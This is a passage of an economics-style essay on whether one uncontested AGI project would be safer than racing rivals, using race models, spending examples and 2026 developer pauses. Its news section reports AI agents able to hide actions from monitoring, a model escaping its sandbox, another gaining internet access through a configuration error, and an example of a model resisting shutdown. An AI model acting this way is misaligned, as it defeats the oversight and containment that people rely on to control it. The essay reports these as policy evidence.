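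Merging four developers into two could therefore increase the danger, even though merging them into one would reduce it. Plans to merge all Western AI projects have this problem if they would leave one Western project facing one Chinese project.

### Racing for something with a negative value

Developers in these two models can be safe without spending resources if they are willing to be slower or weaker. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), developers must instead divide scarce resources between safety and speed. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

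They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

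Suppose that AGI would be worth 60 to the firm that builds it if there is no catastrophe, that every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 50 percent whoever builds AGI. A firm that builds AGI loses 20 on average. If it stays out and a rival builds AGI, it loses 50 on average, so it would rather build AGI itself. Without rivals, there would be no AGI unless the firm built it, so the firm would compare the loss of 20 with zero and decide not to build. This is an advantage of having a single developer, but it only prevents projects that are bad for the developer itself. If AGI were worth 110 to the lone firm, the firm would gain 5 on average and would build it, however much a catastrophe would harm everyone else.

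More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes at the critical size. In a small market, better-funded firms may be safer because they have the resources for both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, as can a cautious public project that competes with private firms.

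Bueno de Mesquita says the three began by asking whether there should be one firm or many. The results they highlight compare larger and smaller groups of competitors, so those results are better evidence for reducing the number of firms than for having only one.

### The hurdle for waiting another month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates a lab's reasons to hurry, which makes it easy to see which ones remain without rivals. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. If it spends less, the period lasts longer and safety research has more time to reduce the danger.

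Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of *H* means that the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this hazard when all labs slow down together. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that value is at least:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

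- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting for its reward.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*κ*.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

A lab that arrives a month earlier gains *r* from getting its reward sooner and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from taking some of its rivals' chances of the prize. But a lab that slows down alone removes only 1/*N* of the danger that all the labs would remove by slowing down together. The value of a month must therefore be *N* times the lab's gain from hurrying, which gives the formula.

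Gan assumes at least two labs, but the formula still works if *N* is 1. The term with *κ* disappears because there is no rival to take the prize from. *Nr* becomes *r* because a lone lab that slows down removes all of the danger rather than a fraction of it. The lone lab's hurdle is then the same as under a common rule, which sets one research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff.

Gan's example uses a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year) and a *κ* of 0.075. At that *κ*, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. With three labs, *π* is 0.5, and the hurdle's two terms are 0.75 percent and 7.5 percent, which add up to 8.25 percent a month. With two labs, *π* is 0.6 and the hurdle is 5 percent a month. The table shows the outcome for each hurdle.

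| Hurdle, percent a month | Whose hurdle it is | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Labs under a common rule, or a lone lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.75 | Three labs, if speed didn't affect who won the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.75 | Three racing labs that each count their own danger in full | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
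| 5.0 | Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 8.25 | Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace in the first row even without a monopoly if each published all its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. Voluntary restraint by one lab has much less effect. If one of three labs slows to that pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of a catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

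### How much the figures depend on Gan's assumptions

The last row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that labs moving at that speed spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half of theirs that way. The other rows are calculated from the same equations with different incentives. Gan calls all the figures illustrative.

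These results are sensitive to several inputs. If the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain were 0.25 instead of 0.5, and *κ* stayed the same, the chance of a catastrophe with three racing labs would be 49 percent. If takeoff at full speed took less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* would make labs choose the assumed research share. The difference in risk between racing and a common rule remains under most of these changes, but it shrinks when the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

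The benefit of waiting also depends on how fast labs learn about safety. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger of any given system by almost two thirds. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power, so the model does not explain how much a lone lab would devote to alignment. It also leaves out the revenue from serving customers, so a lab that could choose would move all the computing power it uses for them to safety. This omission makes the lone lab look better than it should, because a real monopolist would lose sales by making that move, and sales are one of the main things that would compete with alignment research for its chips.

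With one lab, the outcome depends on *r*, and a rate of 3 percent a year assumes that the lab is very patient. Suppose that the head of a government project cares about success only while in office and has a 2.5 percent chance of leaving each month, and so can expect to stay for 40 more months on average. This raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 2.75 percent a month. On Gan's figures, even with no rivals, the project would finish in about 37 months with a 33 percent chance of a catastrophe.

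A temporary monopoly has a similar problem. Gan finds that if a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, it could at best reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but labs with no deadline could reduce the risk to 6 percent.

### A leader that pauses

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other and change their development speed at any time, to any value from 0 to 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

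In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the two firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed *g* and run no risk. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

Whether firms pace or race depends on the danger. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the results are:

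| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. If the leader slows down and its rival races anyway, the leader gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety.

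Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, which seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters rivals from doing so. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much safety to give up.

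Fudenberg and Koh don't model a single firm, but their profit function extends to one. If profit grows at a rate *a* with the firm's own capability and the discount rate is *r*, a firm that starts at the threshold is worth, per unit of its current profit:

1 / (*r* − *ga*) if it paces

1 / (*r* − *a* + hazard) if it races forever

Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5, *r* is 3 and the hazard is 0.8, which is in the middle range.

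| | Value if pacing | Value if racing |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two level firms | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Lone firm whose profit grows at 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Lone firm whose profit grows at 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In this case, two firms could agree to pace themselves, but a lone firm whose profit grew at a rate of 2 would race. The lone firm has more to lose by waiting because it keeps the whole gain from its progress, whereas two racing firms each cancel part of the other's gain.

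The result depends on where the profit comes from. If a firm gains from better AI mostly by taking customers from its rival, a firm that already has all the customers gains much less, and a growth rate of 1 may be more realistic. This resembles Arrow's replacement effect, but here the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate looks like a safety advantage. If better AI mostly creates new uses and new markets, the growth rate may stay near 2. I would not put much weight on either number, but the example shows that removing a rival doesn't have to slow a developer down. This can't happen in the other models because they assume that a rival can only add to the pressure.

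### If the developer misjudges the danger

All these models assume that developers know how dangerous their work is. The developers in Polborn's model know the odds of disaster, though not the exact point at which it strikes. In reality, nobody can confidently calculate the odds of losing control of an advanced AI system.

Polborn himself gives an example of how such calculations can go wrong. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project went ahead. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the scientists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test produced 2.5 times the expected energy because the designers had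 neglected the effect of one ingredient.

Gan's figures imply that a lone lab that thinks the danger is a twentieth of its real size will wait another month only if the real benefit of waiting is at least 5 percent, twenty times the usual hurdle of 0.25 percent. Two racing labs that know the real danger also have a 5 percent hurdle. In the table below, the real probability of a catastrophe at full speed is always 75 percent.

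| Lone lab's estimate of the risk at full speed | Length of takeoff it chooses | Real probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69 months | 6% |
| 37% | 55 months | 12% |
| 12% | 37 months | 33% |
| 7% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 4% | 18 months | 75% |

Removing rivals still helps a lab that is mistaken about the risk. Three racing labs that all thought the risk was 7 percent would go as fast as the model allows and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance of a catastrophe. Rivals therefore do make development faster in the model, but a lone lab would not necessarily be safe.

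Competition could also affect estimates of the danger. When several developers disagree about it, the most optimistic one may set the pace for the rest. A single project avoids that, but it has only one official estimate. If that estimate is too low, no outside developer has the experience to say so, and people inside the project may have good reasons to stay silent.

### If the developer would survive the catastrophe

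The models also assume that the developer loses everything in a catastrophe. Gan's labs lose their whole stake, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose all future profit. This assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but a secure monopolist might stay in business after a smaller one, as noted in the previous section.

Suppose that a lone lab loses only a share *ℓ* of its stake in a catastrophe, and let *S* be the chance of avoiding one. Gan's hurdle for a lone lab becomes:

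hurdle = *r* × (1 − *ℓ* + *ℓS*) / (*ℓS*)

When *ℓ* is 1, the hurdle is *r*. When *ℓ* is 0.13, the lab chooses the pace in the third row of Gan's results, where the hurdle is 2.75 percent a month and the probability of a catastrophe is 33 percent. As *ℓ* falls towards zero, the hurdle rises without limit. A lab with nothing to lose would go at full speed with or without rivals, so in this case even the conclusion that rivals make development faster is false.

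Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that races can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and he calculates how much private liability is needed to make waiting worthwhile. The liability rules discussed in the previous section would give a lone developer the same incentive to wait.

Gan says that even the common rule is not socially optimal, because it leaves out losses outside the labs. The 6 percent risk in the first row is therefore what a patient, well-informed lab would accept for its own sake, and most people would probably find it appalling. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted any of society's losses.

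### If the developer wastes the extra time

In these models, a lab that delays for safety reasons spends the time on safety research, which is why the delay is valuable. None of the models includes a manager who would prefer a quiet life.

In Gan's baseline, half of the danger comes from using systems of a given capability, and it grows with each month they remain in use. The other half comes from training the next system. Suppose everyone at a lab worked half as hard, so that an 18-month takeoff took 36 months, but the lab had learned no more about safety by each stage. The danger from systems in use would double, raising the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent, even though the slower lab would look more cautious to outsiders.

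Slack in safety research alone could do even more harm. In Gan's calculations, safety research over the 69 months that a lone lab would take reduces the danger of a given system to about 0.26 percent of its original level. If slack reduced the rate of learning by a quarter and nobody noticed, the danger would fall only to about 1.2 percent, more than four times as high. A lab that noticed could partly make up for it by slowing down further. Gan's chance of a catastrophe under a common rule is then 7.4 percent instead of 5.8 percent, so slack of this size does much less harm than a race, provided managers know about it and respond.

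Fudenberg and Koh's equations suggest, less reassuringly, that slack could make a lone firm more inclined to go ahead before safety catches up, because waiting would take longer. Their safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, as if somebody else did the safety research, but an uncontested project might do most of it itself. If slack cut the speed from 0.5 to 0.2, the lone firm whose profit grows at 2 would pace only if the hazard was above 1.6, instead of 1.0.

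## What the mechanisms predict for alignment work in an uncontested project

A developer without rivals has no reason to cut corners to finish first, but it also can't lose customers to a competitor if it stops trying. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of alignment work.

Some alignment work makes a model easier to sell, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. Other work would replace a method that the developer already uses. If a project trains its models on people's ratings of the models' answers and somebody finds a safer method, switching to it means retraining the models, rewriting tests and retiring tools that staff spent years building. A third kind of work only lowers the risk of a catastrophe. A model might behave well in every commercial use and still resist a shutdown in circumstances that no customer will create. Finding that out brings in no revenue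 and may delay a profitable release.

### Predictions for each kind of work

The table compares an uncontested project with the same developer facing a close rival. "More" and "less" refer to the amount of useful work, which can fall even when the budget rises.

| Mechanism | Work that makes the model easier to sell | Work that replaces a method in use | Work that only lowers the risk of catastrophe | What would reverse the prediction |
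|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect, with no rival to preempt | Less | Less | No effect | Customers can keep using old models without paying, so only better ones earn money |
| Larger profits and no imitators | More | More | More, if the managers want it | Owners take the profit or spend it on capabilities |
| Lost sales during a changeover | No effect | Less | No effect | Customers wait, or the old method keeps running until the new one works |
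| Prices that depend on the marginal customer | Less | No clear effect | No effect | The customers closest to leaving care most about safety |
| Managerial slack | Slightly less | Much less | Less, and hard to detect | Somebody can judge the work and dismiss the managers |
| Franchise value | More | No clear effect | More, up to the project's own loss | The project would survive a disaster because nobody could replace it |
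| No race to finish first | No clear effect | More | More | Leaders are impatient, expect a rival soon or underestimate the danger |

Work that makes the model easier to sell would probably continue, but more slowly. The project would still pay for improvements that add more to its profit than they cost, but skip some that would be worthwhile only if a rival threatened it. Slack is easiest to spot in this kind of work, because dissatisfied customers complain and use the model less.

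The mechanisms conflict most over whether a project will replace its methods. An uncontested project has time to stop for six months and change how it trains its models. But its senior researchers may have made their names with the old method, and no competitor will embarrass them by succeeding with a new one. The closest evidence is that managers of American manufacturers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones when takeover laws protected them. This supports the prediction that people under less outside pressure are slower to replace what they have, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be in a laboratory. An example from research is the long delay to Novazyme's drug after Genzyme bought the company, though Genzyme may have had scientific reasons for it.

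Customers never paid for work that only lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a developer has no revenue from that work to lose when its rivals disappear. It also loses much less by delaying, and the race models predict a large benefit from that. The share of this benefit the project takes depends on how much its decision-makers would themselves suffer in a catastrophe.

### How much a decision-maker would spend

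Suppose that an AI system has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody does any alignment work, and that spending *s* billion dollars on it reduces the chance to:

chance of catastrophe = 0.4 × e^(−*s*)

The first billion reduces the chance from 40 to about 15 percent, and the second reduces it to about 5 percent. A decision-maker who pays for the work and would lose *L* billion dollars in a catastrophe wants to minimise:

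total expected cost = *s* + *L* × 0.4 × e^(−*s*)

It pays to keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. This happens when:

*s* = ln(0.4 × *L*)

The remaining chance of a catastrophe is then 1/*L*.

| Decision-maker | Loss in a catastrophe, $ billions | Spending, $ billions | Remaining chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5 | 0.7 | 20% |
| Owner of the project | 100 | 3.7 | 1% |
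| Planner who counts everybody's loss | 10,000 | 8.3 | 0.01% |

None of these cases involves a rival. The owner stops at 3.7 billion because another billion would reduce her own expected loss by only about 0.63 billion. It would reduce everybody's expected loss by about 63 billion, but almost all of that benefit would go to other people.

The manager isn't spending his own money, so his choice depends on the ratio of what he would lose in a catastrophe to what he personally loses by funding alignment. Suppose a catastrophe would cost him $10 million in pay and reputation, and each $1 billion he moves from capabilities to alignment costs him $2 million in bonuses and prestige. The ratio is 5, so he behaves like an owner with $5 billion at stake. If each billion cost him only $1,000, the ratio would be 10,000 and he would make the planner's choice. An official on a fixed salary, with no bonus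 for capabilities, might therefore fund alignment more generously than an executive with valuable share options.

A generous budget can still fund too little work if managers waste part of it. If they waste a third of the owner's 3.7 billion and she doesn't notice, the chance of a catastrophe is 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent. If she knows about the waste but can't stop it, she spends 4.9 billion and the chance falls to 1.5 percent.

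The formula is optimistic in assuming that enough money can remove almost all the danger. If 5 of the original 40 percentage points of risk remained whatever anybody spent, the planner would face a total expected cost of about 509 billion even with the best budget, and should build the system only if it was worth more than that. An owner with 100 billion at stake would face a cost of less than 10 billion and might well go ahead.

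### If the catastrophe would also strike the manager

A manager whose AI system killed everyone would die too. One might therefore argue that a manager who neglected alignment must have misjudged the danger, since hardly anybody shirks work that keeps them alive. This is a good objection for the worst catastrophes, because few people would knowingly accept a 20 percent chance of death for a few million dollars.

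But a manager who fears only for his own life ignores everyone else's. Suppose he values his life at $1 billion and each billion of alignment spending still costs him $2 million. The ratio of the two is now 500, so he leaves a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe, 20 times the chance the planner would leave. The difference would be larger if the planner put the cost of losing all human life at more than $10,000 billion.

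People further down the organisation have less reason to try, because each of them has little influence on the result. Suppose 1,000 researchers could each spend an evening rechecking an experiment, and each recheck lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A researcher who values her life at $10 million gains $100 from her own recheck, which may not seem worth the evening. If all 1,000 did it, the chance would fall by a full percentage point and each would gain $100,000. The researchers might therefore neglect the work even if they all know exactly how dangerous the system is.

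Mistaken belief could do as much harm as shirking, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. A planner who thinks the danger is a hundredth of its real size spends 3.7 billion and leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, exactly as a well-informed owner with 100 at stake would. Better incentives would change the owner's choice, but the planner needs better evidence.

Slack can also produce the mistaken belief that a training method is safe. Testing the method takes a lot of tedious work, and the people who chose it may not like the answer. If they put off the test, they can go on sincerely believing that the method is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promises that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing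 the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time. An uncontested project also lacks rivals who would gain from pointing out its mistakes.

### Who could dismiss the managers, and what they could see

A private firm, a state programme and an international consortium would supervise their managers differently. The state could probably dismiss its managers fastest, but secrecy could keep most of the government from knowing that it should. A listed firm would disclose more, but its shareholders might not have the votes to act. A consortium's many supervisors would have to agree before they could act.

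Bostrom proposes a listed company with several classes of shares. For example, an ordinary share might carry one vote and a share in the most powerful class, which could include founders' shares, 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the company's shares, all in that class, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes and could keep managers whom nearly all the other investors wanted to remove. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, and wide ownership could also help with safety. If the controlling shareholders would bear 5 percent of a worldwide loss of 10,000 billion, or 500 billion, they would want to spend 5.3 billion on alignment.

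Public companies have to disclose a lot about themselves, and whistleblower rules give their employees another way to expose problems. The host government could also block a product or halt development until the company met its safety standards. But Bostrom wants to make it as hard as possible for any government to seize the company, so that foreign investors can trust it. That protection might give its managers some of the security that takeover laws gave American executives. He points out that defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across politically important districts, and an AI company might try the same.

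A president can dismiss the head of a state programme without asking shareholders. During the Manhattan Project, however, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the programme, and Harry Truman didn't learn about it while he was vice president. Congress could hardly ask whether the managers were wasting money or taking unreasonable risks. A state AI programme might, understandably, keep similar secrets to stop other countries from stealing its models.

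In a consortium, governments that distrust each other have a reason to inspect the project closely, but each gets only part of the benefit. If nine equal members would together gain 5 from an inspection that costs 1, each gains 0.56, so none will pay for it alone. They also have to agree on what to do with the results. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, required supermajorities for certain decisions, and one of its two governing bodies gave each country a single vote. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys and having the data centres stop unless enough of those countries regularly send their approval. He proposes this to protect foreign investors from a seizure by the American government, but members could also use it to halt unsafe work, which could make them less dependent on a vote to remove anyone.

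### Substitutes for rivalry

Outside auditors can find problems that a developer has missed. In a pilot review in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An auditor can test such a fix fairly directly, but will find it harder to judge whether a research team that found nothing looked hard enough.

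The spending example shows how reliable an audit would have to be. The manager gains about $4 million by spending $0.7 billion on alignment when his owner wants $3.7 billion, even after allowing for his own loss in a catastrophe. If dismissal would cost him $8 million, auditors have to catch him slightly more than half the time to deter him. If the government wants him to spend the planner's $8.3 billion, he gains $13 million by spending $0.7 billion. Dismissal would then not deter him even if auditors always caught him, so the government would need a harsher penalty or a reward for good work.

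thezvi has a related worry about Amodei's proposals for audited risk reports and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers already test their models, so new requirements achieve little unless something happens when the results are bad. He also thinks that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An uncontested project would have less need to hide its methods from competitors. But the auditors would have no other frontier developer to compare it with, and perhaps no other client.

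A project could also have two teams work separately on the same problem. If each team independently had a 30 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one noticed it would be 51 percent. Supervisors could compare the teams' progress, and one team might pursue an approach that the other dismissed. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same tools and report to the same director. The director may also eventually decide that one team is a waste of money. Critics of centralisation cite nuclear fusion, where governments spent decades funding reactors of one basic design, the tokamak. They suspect that better designs never got a chance, although others think that fusion needed better magnets and materials before any design could work.

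Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and letting several private companies adapt and sell them. The companies would compete on the kinds of reliability that customers notice. Their competition would do little to encourage work that only lowers the risk of catastrophe, and most of that work would remain with the central project.

Staged funding gives managers the next part of their budget only when they have met a target. But a funder with only one supplier may not be able to refuse. Suppose a government expects a system worth 30 if it pays the project another 10, and the project has just missed a safety target. By refusing to pay, the government would give up a gain of 20. If another developer could finish the work for 12, it would lose only 2 by refusing. The managers of an uncontested project know this, so they may expect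 the money whatever their test results are. Targets would also favour research that shows progress before the next deadline, which would discourage managers from replacing a method, because doing so often makes the results worse at first.

Liability raises the owner's potential loss. In the spending example, a firm that had to pay for the full 10,000 billion of harm would choose the planner's budget, but no firm has that much money. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had a market value of about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026. A company that could lose at most that much would spend 6.3 billion and leave a 0.08 percent chance of a catastrophe, eight times the planner's figure. That would still be much better than the result with an owner who had 100 billion at stake. Liability would help less in a state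 programme, where taxpayers would pay the damages and the managers might lose only their jobs.

Amodei supports combining regulation with liability for developers who fail to take reasonable care, and thinks neither would be enough alone. Without other frontier developers, a court would have few examples of what reasonable care looks like. After the worst catastrophe, there would be nobody left to sue or collect damages, so liability can only help if courts or insurers charge developers for dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster.

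### Races to the bottom and to the top

Competition can push developers to improve safety as well as to neglect it. Forethought uses this point in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* to argue that merging Western developers would reduce harmful racing by less than people might expect. Rival developers have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Government regulation might limit harmful racing without a merger, and teams inside a merged project could still race each other.

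Amodei describes a further mechanism that works through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. An uncontested project would have no competitors to lose people to. Its researchers could still resign in protest, but they couldn't take their skills to a safer frontier developer.

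Nobody has independently measured how strong this effect is, and Amodei, the executive who describes it, has an interest in believing in it. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race.

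Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project and the American government. Governments could impose checks on the project, but the project wouldn't need them to survive, so they would be easier to abandon than competition. Forethought is very unsure about this conclusion and lists several ways it could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain competing developers. China might not speed up in response to a merger, which would give the Western project a longer lead and more time to pause. The danger from badly aligned AI might also outweigh the danger from concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10 percent, and acknowledges that many people put it higher.

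Critics have challenged that last point most strongly. People can abuse the power of a single project only if they control its AI, so a higher chance of losing control strengthens the case for whichever arrangement is best for alignment. More projects may also mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If each of five developers independently has a 5 percent chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. If all five use the same methods and would make the same mistake, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for a single project. Critics also argue that thieves will steal models from the least secure developer, however well the others protect theirs. One criticism of a merger is that a government might put the only project under somebody who neither understood nor cared about the danger, and no second project would limit the damage.

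Bostrom thinks his ownership model could work with one company or several, though a single company would need extra measures, such as an exclusive government licence. He doesn't choose between the two. If AI is like other technologies, he would expect competition to bring faster progress and lower prices. If it carries an extraordinary risk of disaster, it may be important for the leading developer to be able to pause while its alignment team tests additional safeguards. With several companies, if one refuses to sell a harmful product, another may sell it instead.

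His argument shows that a leader without close rivals could pause without losing much, but not that it would. Forethought also notes that a project could have political reasons to keep going. If a government justified the merger by promising to beat China, it might find a pause harder to defend at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

### Pauses by AI developers in 2026

Several AI developers delayed work for safety reasons in 2026, though all of them had rivals. In February, Anthropic explicitly linked such delays to competition when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked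 a significant lead over a competitor. An uncontested project would always have such a lead, so it could never use this exception.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, one of its most advanced models, fits the same reasoning. Amodei said in October that the company had held the model back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He estimated that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic seems to have used part of its lead for caution, as Bostrom hopes a front-runner would. But the estimate comes from the company itself, so it is hard to know how much of its lead it really lost.

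OpenAI paused training while its rivals were close. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this second pause ended on October 1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during that pause, on September 22.

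In the simplest race models, a developer doesn't stop while a close competitor keeps going. OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that rivalry leaves room for some caution, at least after a visible failure. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its defences, which uncovered flaws that had let agents reach the live internet. But the pause doesn't show how much caution rivalry allows. Eleven days is short compared with the time it takes to develop a frontier model, and the failure also threatened OpenAI directly. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. Franchise value can therefore explain the pause without any concern for the wider world.

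On November 30, Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause, which didn't follow a particular accident. The company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the company was transferring more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

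Part of this work protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. The company wanted time to make its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. A competitor that stole them would get an expensive product almost free, so a company with rivals has a commercial reason to prevent theft. An uncontested project would worry mainly about a thief who could become a rival. The transfer of staff to alignment is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, although some of their work may also make the models easier to sell.

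Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the announcement, since only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the delay is more likely to have been real. In the meantime, Anthropic released new versions of its existing models on November 9.

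Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, or even that they don't consider six weeks very costly, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day as the index provider MSCI added them to its global indexes.

The company was also under pressure from people who could go elsewhere or compare it with competitors. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it wasn't a safe AI lab. An uncontested project could face similar criticism from former employees and campaigners, but it wouldn't have to fear losing customers or recruits to a competitor as a result.

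Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how much competition shortens a voluntary delay. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own, with an exemption for alignment and security work. Its wish to keep up with rivals probably explains part of the difference, though the company also calls the shorter wait an experiment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, also proposes shared safety standards but defends competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

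An uncontested project could adopt the 90-day wait without losing its place to a rival, but its managers would still have to want the delay and use it for alignment work. Anthropic may soon offer more evidence on how a developer with rivals makes such choices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, and expects to start training its next model that month.
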